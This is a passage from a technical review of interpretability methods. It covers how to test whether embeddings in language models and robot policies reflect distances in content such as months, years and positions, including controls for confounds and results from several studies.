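The choice of test items can also hide real structure. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) analyses four artificial neurons that represent a position on a ring. Each neuron responds most strongly at its preferred position, and its response falls with the cosine of the angular distance from that position, reaching zero at 90 degrees. The preferred positions are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can be rotated by any angle around the ring.

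Suppose the ring is the calendar and a researcher tests only January, April, July and October. If the neurons' preferred positions are exactly those months, each month activates one neuron, and all four months are 1.41 apart. If the preferred positions shift by 45 degrees, each month activates two neurons and shares one with each of its neighbours. January is then 1 from April and 1.41 from July, so the distances are in the right order. Yet both versions contain the same information, because subtracting the responses of opposite neurons gives the exact position on the ring. Testing all twelve months removes most of the difference, with a correlation between embedding distance and calendar distance of 0.89 for the first version and 0.92 for the second.

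### Unequal weight

A network can compute two properties equally well even though one affects its distances far more than the other. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks on lists of 32 binary digits. Each network was trained to output an easy feature, the value of one digit, and a hard feature, whether an odd number of four other digits were 1. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new lists. The researchers then measured how much variance each feature explained in the last layer before the output.

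*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which later discussed these experiments, puts the easy feature's share of the variance at over 50% and the hard feature's at around 5%. If each feature takes its two values equally often, a tenfold difference in variance means that changing the easy feature moves the average embedding about 3.2 times as far as changing the hard one. In a plot of the first two principal components, the points formed two clusters that depended entirely on the easy feature.

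The order of learning is part of the cause. Networks learned the easy feature almost at once, and its share of the variance kept growing long after that. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap in variance between the two features but did not close it. Hard features can also take several forms inside a network. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and each leaves a different pattern in the activations. When the researchers trained on the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four digits, the gap disappeared. They found similar biases in transformers and image networks, though some combinations of task, architecture and training method reversed them.

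These biases can make comparisons between networks misleading. A network trained on both features looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained on several hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easier tasks with the same inputs.

In the scanned notices, the typeface affects every letter and the month only one word, so the typeface could easily be the stronger feature. A low correlation between whole-embedding distances and the calendar would then be poor evidence that the network does not represent the month. Comparing only notices in the same typeface, or fitting a separate weight to each variable, can reveal the month's effect. The low correlation would still correctly show that distances in the whole embedding do not track the month.

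A similarity test can mislead when two systems share a signal that is irrelevant to the task. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) shows this in a simulation that kept the correlation between the signals behind the two systems' decisions fixed while adding shared fluctuations unrelated to the task. As these fluctuations grew, they obscured the task-related part of the similarity analysis, while a measure based only on the decision signals was generally unaffected.

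### Inherited distances

Some inputs have roughly the right distances before a network processes them. Suppose a researcher represents each species by 1,000 letters of its DNA, encoding each letter as a one-hot vector. Two species that differ at 20 letters are √40, or about 6.3, apart, and two that differ at 200 letters are 20 apart. Closely related species usually differ at fewer letters, so these distances reflect the evolutionary tree before any training.

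Random processing preserves such distances surprisingly well. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, from 1984, concerns any n points in a space of any dimension, and any ε between 0 and 1. It guarantees a linear map f into k dimensions, where k is at most a constant times ln(n)/ε², such that for every pair of points u and v

(1 − ε)‖u − v‖² ≤ ‖f(u) − f(v)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖u − v‖²

If k is somewhat larger, a suitably scaled projection onto a random k-dimensional subspace will almost certainly satisfy the condition. For 384 points and ε = 0.5, using 400 dimensions gives a better than 99% chance that all 73,536 pairs satisfy it. Each distance is then multiplied by a factor between 0.71 and 1.22, whether the original vectors had a thousand dimensions or a million.

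A researcher could therefore read evolutionary distance from a random projection of the raw DNA. Finding the same distance in a subspace of a trained network's activations is only weak evidence that the network has learned the tree, or that it uses the tree for anything. Finding it in two or three dimensions would be stronger evidence, because the lemma gives no useful guarantee in so few dimensions, provided the researcher did not use the tree to find those dimensions.

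The remedy is to compute the same score for the raw input, for a random projection of it, and for an untrained network with the same architecture. These baselines can be high. Lampinen and colleagues could decode the easy feature in their experiments from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Jalouzot and colleagues found that an untrained BERT had nearly the same profile of grammatical distances as the trained one.

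The baselines matter more for some content than for others. A model that has one token for each month starts from one-hot vectors, so a ring in calendar order has to come from training. But if a model splits years into digits, even an untrained network may place "1914" closer to "1915" than to "1939", because it shares three digits with the first and only two with the second.

An embedding can inherit its distances from the raw input and still have the property. If distances in both the raw input and the trained network track the content, a head can use them. The baselines only rule out the claim that training produced the property.

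### Flexible hypotheses

A researcher who tries seven content metrics at 32 layers and two tokens makes 448 comparisons. Even if none of the metrics is related to the embeddings, about 22 of these should be significant at the 5% level. A permutation test can correct for this if it repeats the whole search. The researcher records the best of the 448 scores after each shuffle of the labels, then compares the best score from the unshuffled labels with these.

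The other control is to split the data. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) selected each network's layer on one set of stimuli and reported its score on a separate set. For comparisons with human similarity judgments, the two sets contained different concepts.

Fitting a linear map to the embeddings gives them much more freedom to match the data, and testing on held-out data does not fully correct for this. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used 4.5 million answers from people who saw three pictures and chose the odd one out. They fitted a linear map to the embeddings of each of 20 vision networks so that the distances predicted these answers. Then they used one fitted network at a time to generate artificial answers, with as much random variation as there is between people.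 They fitted new linear maps for all 20 networks to these artificial answers to see whether the network that generated them would predict them best.

With more data, the procedure identified the right network more often, but its accuracy stayed below 80% even with millions of answers and with predictions scored on new images. Guessing would be right 5% of the time. The errors were also systematic: some networks were picked too often as the source of answers that others had generated. Avitan and Golan attribute the errors mainly to how the linear map changes the geometry and to the number of dimensions that matter after the mapping. More flexible maps predict better but make the networks harder to tell apart.

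The same check would work for content metrics. A researcher could generate artificial embeddings from a ring, a line and a set of clusters, add realistic noise, and count how often the full procedure picks the right shape. Researchers tried the logarithmic scale for years in GPT-2 after an even scale had failed, so it also needs a test on new data.

### Agreement between models

Close agreement between the distances in two separately trained models does not prove that both have found the true distances. *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues, 2022) replaces each embedding with a list of its cosine similarities to a fixed set of inputs, called anchors. Rotating or rescaling all the embeddings leaves this list unchanged. The paper tests the method on about 20,000 words in FastText and Word2Vec, two sets of word vectors trained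 on different data. The original vectors for the same word had an average cosine of 0.01 between the two sets. With 300 anchors, the average cosine between the lists was 0.86.

If two networks' lists of cosines agree, that is good evidence that their vectors have similar angles, but the comparison doesn't test whether those angles match distances in the content. If both networks learned only the typeface from last year's notices, their lists could agree perfectly even though neither set of vectors encodes the month.

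*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) collects evidence that separately trained embeddings of text, images, sound and brain signals share an underlying geometry. In one study it reviews, researchers matched images to words without paired examples and got 51.1% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Other results are much weaker. Similarities between words in brain recordings correlated with those in two language models at only about 0.086 and 0.057 on average.

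Ramidi and Scharp reject the view, held by some writers, that such agreement is a sign that models are converging on a fundamental level of reality. They point out that the shared structure could come from the embedding algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. For instance, two models trained on separate collections of mostly northern-hemisphere text might both place "January" near "snow", even though January is a summer month in Sydney.

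Ramidi and Scharp also count alignment by a simple linear map as evidence that two embedding spaces have nearly identical structure. This test is too weak for comparing distances, because a linear map can change them, for example by turning a squashed ring back into a circle. A close match also doesn't show how the models work. According to *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, standard measures cannot distinguish networks with the same internal circuits from networks whose combined outputs look the same.

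Testing more models does not help if they all share the same confound. Each model needs its own comparison with the content metric, on inputs where the suspected confound does not vary with the content.

### Source and language in text embeddings

A document's source or language can confound such a test. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) combined documents from different sources or languages and found that, in commercial and open text-embedding models, source or language often affected distances more than subject did. For German and French summaries of Swiss court cases, the first principal component separated the two languages almost exactly. Fan and colleagues suggest that training contributes, because contrastive learning often draws each batch of examples from a single source, and different sources can then drift into different regions of the space.

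They model an embedding as

X = B_z Z + B_c C + B_u U + noise

where Z is the content, C is a known nuisance variable such as language, U stands for unknown ones, and the matrices B determine how each affects the embedding. The dot product of two embeddings then contains a term for the content, a term for the language, and terms that mix them. To remove the language, they used an existing method called LEACE. It finds the linear map, plus a shift, that removes all correlation between the embedding and C while changing the embeddings as little as possible in mean squared distance.

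In the searches below, the score is the share of documents whose counterpart about the same case came first in the results. For clusters, the score is purity, the share of documents that belong to their cluster's most common topic.

| Documents | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | E5-large | 0.175 | 0.826 |
| Swiss cases, German and French | E5-base | 0.178 | 0.748 |
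| US Supreme Court cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | E5-small | 0.176 | 0.353 |
| Clusters of bills and newspaper articles | GIST-small | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| Clusters of executive orders and newspaper articles | E5-small | 0.289 | 0.290 |

The improvement correlated at 0.79 with the share of variance in the first principal component. Erasers fitted to one collection did not harm two models' performance on unrelated legal and news searches. But erasing source information didn't improve results for English news articles from dozens of sources, many with only a few articles each. All these scores depend on which documents are nearest, so they are evidence about the order of distances rather than their sizes.

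Fan and colleagues acknowledge that erasure can also damage the content if the content is correlated with the nuisance variable. Last year's notices are an extreme case because their typeface changed on 1 July. Suppose the embedding contains a ring of months with radius 1 and a separate coordinate for the typeface. LEACE would subtract the average of January to June from those six months and the average of July to December from the others. May and August would move from 1.41 to 0.13 apart, while June and July would move from 0.52 to 0.77 apart. Fitting the eraser to notices that combine every month with both typefaces would avoid this.

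LEACE needs labels for the nuisance variable, which researchers often don't have. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) replaced these labels with clusters found in the embeddings. For Swiss court cases in three languages, the clusters gave the same results as true labels to three decimal places. After erasure, a linear probe for the language scored 0.577, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For US Supreme Court cases from three sources, the probe scored 0.699 with clusters and 0.615 with true labels, but searches worked almost equally well with both.

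Better search results therefore don't prove that the source has been erased. Kiepura and colleagues also found that a nonlinear probe could sometimes recover much of the nuisance variable when a linear probe was close to guessing. Suppose half the old-type notices have a coordinate of −1, the other half have +1, and all the new-type notices have 0. Both groups average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but the size of the coordinate identifies the typeface every time. To check whether an eraser has worked, a researcher should try both kinds of probe and measure the distances again.

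### Threats and controls

| Threat | Control |
|---|---|
| Another property varies with the content | Change the content and the other property separately |
| A few test items hide the structure | Test many values of the content |
| An easy feature dominates the distances | Hold it constant, or fit a weight to each variable |
| The raw input already has the distances | Score the raw input, a random projection and an untrained network |
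| The researcher tries many metrics, layers or maps | Repeat the search on shuffled labels, and report on new items |
| Models share a confound | Compare each model with the content metric directly |
| Source or language affects text distances | Erase it using balanced data, then test with linear and nonlinear probes |

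## What has been measured in language models and robot policies?

Most published measurements use only some of these controls. Some researchers compare embedding distances with a content metric, and others compare them with the model's own answers or a second group of embeddings.

### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues made the most direct comparison with a content metric. For the years 1900 to 1999, they took activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small and used a sparse autoencoder to extract the part that represents the year. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. The extracted vectors formed a curve along which the years fell almost exactly in order, with a Spearman correlation above 0.99.

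The years lie in order along the curve, which supports a homeomorphism. But a test for a local isometry with the ordinary distance |x − y| failed, because recent years were spaced farther apart along the curve. The researchers then tried the scale log(2019 − year) on the same hundred years and found a Pearson correlation of 0.99.

A correlation coefficient can be high despite this kind of failure. If the years followed the logarithmic scale exactly, distances along the curve would correlate at about 0.93 with ordinary differences in years, even though the distortion is 5.8.

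The logarithmic scale still needs a fresh test, which newer models could provide. If the scale depends on how long ago a year was when the training text ended, the constant fitted to a model trained on later text should be later than 2019.

For dates, Modell and colleagues gave an OpenAI text-embedding model the strings "1st January" to "31st December". The correlation of 0.97 with distance around the calendar is better evidence for a local isometry than the result for years, because they chose this metric in advance. But each date had only one string, so the test could not measure how far rephrasing a date would move its embedding. Dates in the same month also share a word, which alone could bring their embeddings closer together, though it can't explain why the months come in calendar order.

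The same model arranged colour names in a loop from red through purple, blue, green, yellow and orange back to red. The researchers took the names from a large online survey and put each one after the words "The color of the object is". They removed greyish and very bright colours, names that came from things such as fruits and gemstones, and some outliers. Even so, they considered an isometry with distance around the colour wheel only weakly plausible. One likely reason is that distance around the wheel ignores brightness and saturation, so it is zero between a dark red and a vivid red of the same hue.

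All three results concern one part of an embedding rather than distances between whole embeddings. The text embeddings fit these metrics only after projection onto their first few principal components, and the sparse autoencoder had already isolated the years.

### Comparing activations with answers

Wurgaft and colleagues compared a model's activations with its answers. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day is four days after Monday, and similar questions about months, letters and ages. They took activations from layer 28 of 32, reduced them to 64 dimensions with PCA, and averaged them over all questions with the same answer. Then they fitted a smooth curve through the averages.

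They treated the outputs in a similar way. Each output was a list of probabilities, one for each possible answer and one for all other tokens together. They measured the difference between two such lists, p and q, with the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√p_i − √q_i)²)

This distance is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no answer in common. If a model always answers with certainty, Monday is at distance 1 from both Tuesday and Thursday. The direct distance is therefore of little use for answers that are far apart, so the researchers instead measured length along a curve fitted through the outputs. The table gives the correlation of this length with two distances between activations.

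| Task | Length along the activation curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

If both curves were circles with evenly spaced values, straight-line distance would score 0.99 for weekdays and 0.97 for months. The measured score for months is much lower, which suggests that at least one of the curves is distorted or has unevenly spaced values.

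The correlations of 0.999 are less decisive than they look, because Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order of the answers when they fitted both curves. If a layer represented ages as one-hot vectors and the model always gave the right age with certainty, the two sets of path lengths would have a correlation of 1. Fitting both curves to the same shuffled order would give a baseline.

Activations can match behaviour without matching the calendar. For example, if a model often confuses June with July, its activations for the two months might be unusually close, and so might its outputs. The two curves would then match each other, but distances along them would not match the number of months. The results support a local isometry between activations and behaviour, but only a homeomorphism between activations and content.

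### Steering along the curve

To test whether the model uses the curve, Wurgaft and colleagues changed the activations and observed the effect on the answers. Their method has five steps:

1. Choose two answers, such as Tuesday and Friday, and take the average activation for each.
2. Draw a path between the two averages, either straight or along the fitted curve, and mark 50 points on it.
3. Give the model a question, and replace its activation at the chosen layer with the first point.
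4. Run the remaining layers and record the probabilities of the answers.
5. Repeat this for the other points, and average the results over 16 questions.

They then measured how far the output at each point departed from the model's normal outputs. The departure is −log Σ √(p_i q_i), where p is the output and q is the nearest point on the output curve. It is 0 if p and q are identical and grows as they diverge.

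They also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve, such as one that shifts probability from Thursday through Friday and Saturday to Sunday, and used an optimisation procedure to search for activations that would produce those outputs. If the model uses the activation curve, the activations found this way should lie close to it. In the table, R² measures this closeness, and the last column gives the R² of a straight line for comparison.

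| Task | Departure, curved path | Departure, straight path | R², activations found by search | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Replacing the activations changed the answers, so the later layers use what this layer represents. Straight paths also moved the outputs about 2.8 times as far from normal as curved paths did, but part of that difference comes from how the curve was built. The curve from Tuesday to Friday passes through the average activations for Wednesday and Thursday, so we would expect those answers to appear along the way.

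The reverse test doesn't have this problem, because the search could have found activations far from the curve that gave the same outputs. For three of the tasks, it mostly did not find such activations. This is better evidence that the model's answers depend on the curve. The result for ages was much weaker. The search also covered only 32 of the 64 dimensions used to fit the curve, so it would have missed any solutions outside those 32.

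Layer 28 is close to the output, so some resemblance between its activations and the answers is unsurprising. In all four tasks, the answer is a value of the content variable. Wurgaft and colleagues note that more abstract concepts, such as a model's tendency to flatter its user, would show up less directly in the outputs, and that nobody has tested whether the same correspondence holds for them.

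### Arrangements learned from a prompt or a video

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues used distances that the model could not have learned in training. They assigned arbitrary words to the 25 points of a square grid and gave the model a long random walk over the grid, written as a list of words. Two words were neighbours only because they often came next to each other in the prompt.

Distances along the surface formed by the activations correlated at 0.99 with distances along the surface formed by the outputs, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. For words on a cylinder with 9 points in each direction, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. The researchers could also move the output sideways across the grid while keeping it in nearly the same row, or up and down while keeping it in nearly the same column, so the surface had something like two independent coordinates.

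However, the surface was curved like part of a sphere rather than flat like the grid. The researchers attribute this to the walk visiting the inner points more often than the edges. The embedding distances therefore reflected how often the words occurred as well as how many steps separated them.

The researchers also trained a small network to predict the next frame of a video in which a car tries to climb out of a valley. The content variable was the car's position. Lengths along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with lengths along the output curve, but straight-line distances had a correlation of only 0.06. The activation curve folds back on itself, so a car at the left wall and a car near the goal on the right have similar embeddings.

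The 0.99 is weak evidence here because the researchers calculated the "output" from the activations. They gave each position a probability based on the distance between the current activation and the average activation for that position, so both sets of lengths came from the same vectors. The predicted frames are more informative. The car in them climbed smoothly as the researchers moved along the curve, but along the straight line it became blurred or ambiguous in position and then jumped to the end.

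### Counting characters

A language model can also use a curve to calculate something it never states in its answer. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than individual characters, so it has to work out how many characters each line contains. In one example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. If the next word is "tin", it fits, because it takes 4 characters including the space before it. If the next word is "aluminum", which takes 9, the model predicts a line break.

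Gurnee and colleagues averaged a model's activations for each number of characters in the current line, from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six principal components to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe could still predict the count after the first layer with an R² of 0.985, because the count increases steadily along one direction. The probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model represents the count along a straight line, since the probe doesn't measure how the curve moves in other directions.

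The researchers also found ten features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows, so the model probably distinguishes counts more finely near the start of a line. If so, the ordinary difference between two counts would fail as a content metric for a local isometry, much as |x − y| failed for calendar years in GPT-2.

Even the order of distances is doubtful, because similarity doesn't seem to fall steadily as two counts move apart. Gurnee and colleagues trained a separate probe for each count, and each probe also responded weakly to counts some way off on either side. They explain these weaker responses as the result of a compromise. Giving each of 150 counts its own dimension would use too many dimensions, while placing them all on a straight line would make neighbouring counts too hard to tell apart. The evidence is strong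 for decodability and for a continuous curve, but not for any of the stricter conditions.

There is unusually good evidence that the model uses the curve. Removing the subspace that contains it substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the aluminium example, the researchers also subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count. This changed where the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six-dimensional part of the activation.

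They also worked out how the model compares the current count with the width of the line. An attention head scores pairs of tokens with a dot product, after multiplying their vectors by learned matrices. Some heads rotate one curve so that it lines up with the other at a fixed offset. As a simplified illustration, suppose count i lies on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees, and width k lies at 2k degrees. If a head rotates the counts by 10 degrees, the dot product is

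cos(2(k − i) − 10°)

and it is largest when k − i = 5, which means that five characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together give a more precise estimate.

In this simplified version, the calculation works only because similarity depends on the difference between two values. If the counts were one-hot vectors, a head could learn each matching pair separately, but the pairs would not share a common rotation.

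### Dates and places in names

The Manifold Probe, with which Modell looked for release dates in the names of songs, films and books, works in two stages. First, it looks for a function of the date that a linear function of the activation can predict as well as possible. The function might be the year itself, or it might be high for one decade and low for the rest. The probe then finds further functions that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Second, it uses regression to find the direction u_k in which the activations move as each function f_k changes. The estimated curve is

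φ(z) = f₁(z)u₁ + f₂(z)u₂ + …

Modell fitted the probe to Llama 2 7B's activations for half of the 29,503 works and tested it on the other half. The most predictable function was close to the year. When he recombined the first five functions so that each was near zero for most dates, they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. On the test data at layer 16, the probe predicted these five with an R² between 0.34 and 0.44, so individual works were scattered widely. He also applied the method to 17,381 places in the United States, where many of the recombined functions picked out single states.

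To test whether the model uses this representation, Modell wrote a prompt about the release date of each of 1,400 works from the test data. At the last token of the title, he added a large multiple of φ(z) for a target year z. He then measured the probability that the model would answer within two years of the target. The intervention worked best at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work. Its effect fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20.

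Yet the date was about as easy to predict from the later layers as from the middle ones. By those layers, later tokens had presumably already received the relevant information. A probe can therefore find a variable in a layer where changing it no longer affects the answer.

These results support decodability and use. The fitted curve is continuous because the method builds it from smooth functions, so its continuity isn't an independent finding. Since the probe gives a vector for every date, a researcher could test for a local isometry by comparing lengths along the curve with the number of years between dates.

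The probe assumes that an embedding is the sum of one vector for the content and another for everything else. If this were exactly true, changing the surrounding sentence would shift every word's embedding by the same vector. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) tested this in 23 models by placing about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that asked for something specific, such as the feelings the word evokes. They found that the shift differed between words.

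The shifts had a common direction, but individual words deviated from it. Converted to an angle, the spread reported by Hu and colleagues means that a word's shift typically pointed 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction, compared with 90 degrees for unrelated directions. Abstract words varied more in direction than concrete ones. These sentences change what the model has to process as well as the phrasing, so changing only the phrasing might have a smaller effect. Even so, the distance between "March" and "April" in one sentence template may not hold in another, so a test for a metric embedding needs to check several templates.

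### Water and temperature

Cowley and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence. Their rank correlation of 0.62 between water words and Celsius temperatures compares one set of embeddings with another. They use the number of degrees only to decide which steps to pair, so the result doesn't show that any of the conditions relating an embedding to its content metric holds. The closest condition is preserved order of distances, but the correlation compares the order of similarities between steps, and the two orders match only partly.

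The agreement is fairly robust. With Fahrenheit temperatures, the correlation was again 0.62, compared with 0.30 for shuffled labels. The correlation exceeded the shuffled baseline at every layer tested and was strongest at layers 4 and 5. The agreement also appeared in the 32-billion-parameter models OLMo 3.1 and Qwen3.

The water words and the Celsius temperatures don't appear to share a simple marker for heat. Cowley and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to list the 20 strongest features for "boiling water" and for 100 °C, and the two lists had no features in common. Neither group had a single "warmer" direction. The average cosine between steps from colder to warmer was 0.16 among the water words and 0.24 among the Celsius temperatures.

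Many of the temperature vectors may not represent temperature well. When the researchers added these vectors to the model's activations to make it write about the corresponding temperatures, only 40% of the Celsius vectors and 23% of the Fahrenheit vectors scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 2. Noise of this kind would normally reduce the agreement, so it's unlikely to have produced the result. The study also provides no evidence that the model uses the shared arrangement. Cowley and colleagues say that showing this would require tracing the calculation inside the network, as Gurnee and colleagues did for line breaks.

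### Positions and distances in robot policies

Robots make it easier to choose a content metric, because researchers can measure positions in centimetres and angles in degrees. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Its main subject is MolmoBot, which combines a vision-language model that processes the images and instruction with an "action expert" that produces the movements. In simulation, the researchers could move one object without changing anything else.

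Straight-line distance matched content most clearly for the gripper's position. At layer 20 of the vision-language model, a three-dimensional subspace was enough to predict the gripper's position with an R² of 0.92 in simulated houses not used in the fitting. For the target object's position, the R² was 0.75. More dimensions did not improve either prediction.

When the researchers moved the gripper or the target by a known amount, an orthogonal map predicted well how the embedding moved within the subspace. Such a map can rotate or reflect but can't stretch one direction more than another. Straight paths through the room also stayed nearly straight in the subspace. This is approximately a scaled isometry, the strictest condition, but only for a subspace that the researchers selected using the true positions. This part of the network receives no readings from the robot's joints, so its information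 about the positions must come from images.

By contrast, the network seems to encode the distance from the gripper to the target in two ways, even though it is a single number, with a fine code for grasping and a coarse one for approaching. The researchers trained one linear probe on distances below 15 cm and another on distances from 15 to 70 cm. Removing 32 directions used by the far probe reduced the R² for far distances from 0.84 to nearly zero, but the R² for near distances remained at 0.71. Removing the near probe's directions instead reduced the R² mainly for near distances.

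The two probes' directions were also almost at right angles, with a cosine of 0.04. This is weaker evidence than the removal experiment, because copies of a single probe fitted to different halves of the data had a cosine of only about 0.2. In another control, a simulation with only one code, the near and far probes had a cosine above 0.9, so splitting the range doesn't by itself produce separate directions.

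In a plot of the two codes, the embeddings trace an L. Suppose each arm has one unit of length per centimetre and the corner is at 15 cm. The embeddings of 5 cm and 25 cm are then each 10 units from the corner. The straight line between them is 14.1 units long, but the path around the corner is 20 units long, which matches the 20 cm difference. Path length can therefore match content distance when the path changes direction, but not when its scale changes. If the fine code used four units per centimetre and the coarse code used one, no single factor could convert path length into centimetres. Path length could still match a content metric that counts centimetres near the target more heavily, as the logarithmic scale does for recent years.

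### Angles, edits and pauses

The robot's wrist can turn from −172.8 to +172.8 degrees. The two extremes look almost the same because they are only about 14 degrees apart, but the joint can't cross that gap. As the researchers turned the wrist through its range, the embeddings in the action expert traced an open arc with its ends far apart. The arc matches how far the joint has to turn, measured along a line, rather than how the hand looks, measured around a circle.

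However, the action expert receives the joint angle as a number, so this arrangement may come from its input. In simulation, the researchers overrode the joint limit and rotated the wrist a full turn. The activation in the vision-language model, which receives only the images, returned to its starting point, but the action expert's activation did not.

The researchers then edited the wrist angle in the action expert's activations. The wrist turned in the opposite direction to the edit, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit. When the edit was held in place at every step, the wrist turned by 1.0 to 1.3 times the edit, again in the opposite direction. The network uses the angle as an estimate of where the wrist is and corrects for the apparent error, much as warming a thermostat's sensor makes a heated room colder. If the angle were a command, adding 20 degrees would have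 turned the wrist by 20 degrees. Evidence that a network uses a variable therefore doesn't show which way editing that variable will change the network's behaviour.

The researchers also analysed recordings of real robots, using MolmoBot, π0.5 and MolmoAct2. They could predict the gripper's position in all three models, with an R² of 0.78 to 0.92. The wrist angle was harder to predict, with an R² of 0.52 to 0.69. The recordings did not include the target's position, so the researchers used the distance to the place where the robot eventually grasped something. All three models had separate codes for near and far distances, and these were sharper in π0.5 and MolmoAct2 than in MolmoBot, which had trained only in simulation.

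The activations of MolmoBot's action expert also form separate clusters for four phases of a task: reaching, grasping, transporting and placing. When the researchers froze the arm during reaching, the activations shifted towards the grasping cluster, and the share of steps with a command to close the gripper rose by 43 percentage points. Freezing the arm during placing reduced that share by 68 points. The researchers suggest that the arm in the training demonstrations stops moving when the gripper opens or closes, so stillness predicts a change of phase. If they are right, stillness is a spurious feature, because it no longer predicts the phase when the arm pauses for another reason.

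## Why would such an embedding reduce reliance on spurious features?

If freezing MolmoBot's arm had hardly changed the activations, the later layers would have had little difference to respond to. A metric embedding of the content limits how much any nuisance variable can change the vector, because inputs with the same content must have nearly the same vector. How much this helps depends on how close those vectors are and how strongly the head reacts to small differences.

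### A bound on the head's response

Choose units so that the scale factor is 1, and suppose that every pair of inputs satisfies

| ‖Ψ(x) − Ψ(x′)‖ − d(z(x), z(x′)) | ≤ ε

Two notices about March are at content distance 0, so their embeddings are at most ε apart, whatever their typefaces. Suppose also that the head h has Lipschitz constant L, meaning that |h(u) − h(v)| ≤ L‖u − v‖ for all vectors u and v. For a linear head with weights w, L is the length of w. If x and x′ have the same content, then

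|h(Ψ(x)) − h(Ψ(x′))| ≤ L‖Ψ(x) − Ψ(x′)‖ ≤ Lε

With L = 2 per month and ε = 0.1 months, changing the typeface alters the head's score by at most 0.2. If ε = 0, the change doesn't affect the score. This works without anyone having to list the nuisance variables.

The bound uses only pairs with the same content. A layer that represents the months as one-hot vectors and ignores everything else, or one that gives every input the same vector, also gives such pairs identical embeddings. The rest of the definition keeps the embeddings of different contents apart. Let D be the smallest content distance between two contents with different labels, which is one month for June and July. Suppose the head copies the label of the nearest training example. A new notice about June is at most ε from any training notice about June, and at least D − ε from any training notice with the other label. So if training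 covered every month, the head is right whenever ε is less than D/2, or half a month, even if the typeface predicted every training label.

Spacing the months evenly in a ring matters when the training data doesn't cover every month. Suppose a model is trained on last year's notices, none of which mention May, and one of its layers encodes the month as a one-hot vector along with a faint trace of the typeface. A linear head whose weights start at zero will still have zero weight on the May coordinate after training, so on a May notice even a faint trace of the typeface can determine the answer. If the layer instead places the months in a ring, May lies between April and June, and the head can classify it by its position.

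### How scale decides between two features

With a linear head, the size of a spurious feature in the embedding can determine how much the head relies on it. Suppose the embedding has two coordinates, a core feature equal to ±α and a spurious feature equal to ±β, and both signs match the label in every training example. Any weights with w₁α + w₂β ≥ 1 classify the training data with a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The maximum-margin classifier is the one with the shortest weight vector:

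w = (α, β) / (α² + β²)

In a test case where the two features disagree, its score for the class that the core feature indicates is

(α² − β²) / (α² + β²)

| α | β | Weights | Score when the features disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | (0.20, 0.40) | −0.6 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | (0.99, 0.10) | 0.98 |

A negative score means the head follows the spurious feature. Both features predict the training labels perfectly, so only their sizes determine which one the head follows. In the last row, the Lipschitz bound allows the score to change by up to 0.20 when the spurious feature flips, but the score changes by only 0.02 because the head also gives a small feature a small weight.

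The same is true of the scanned notices. Suppose the months lie on a ring of radius 1 and the typeface is a third coordinate, so that changing the typeface moves the embedding by t. Neighbouring months are 0.52 apart. If t is below 0.52, a maximum-margin head trained on last year's notices classifies all of this year's correctly. Above 0.52, it misclassifies January and June, the months nearest the boundary. Above 0.86, it also misclassifies February and May. Above 1.00, the distance between months two apart, it misclassifies all six months from January to June.

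Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, derive the general rule. They rotate the embeddings onto their principal components and rescale each component to variance 1. If v_k is the weight on the k-th rescaled component and λ_k is its original variance, the squared length that the maximum-margin classifier minimises is

Σ v_k² / λ_k

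Training a head with an ℓ2 penalty adds a multiple of the squared length of its weights to the loss. If one component has ten times the variance of another, relying on it to the same extent adds a tenth as much to the penalty.
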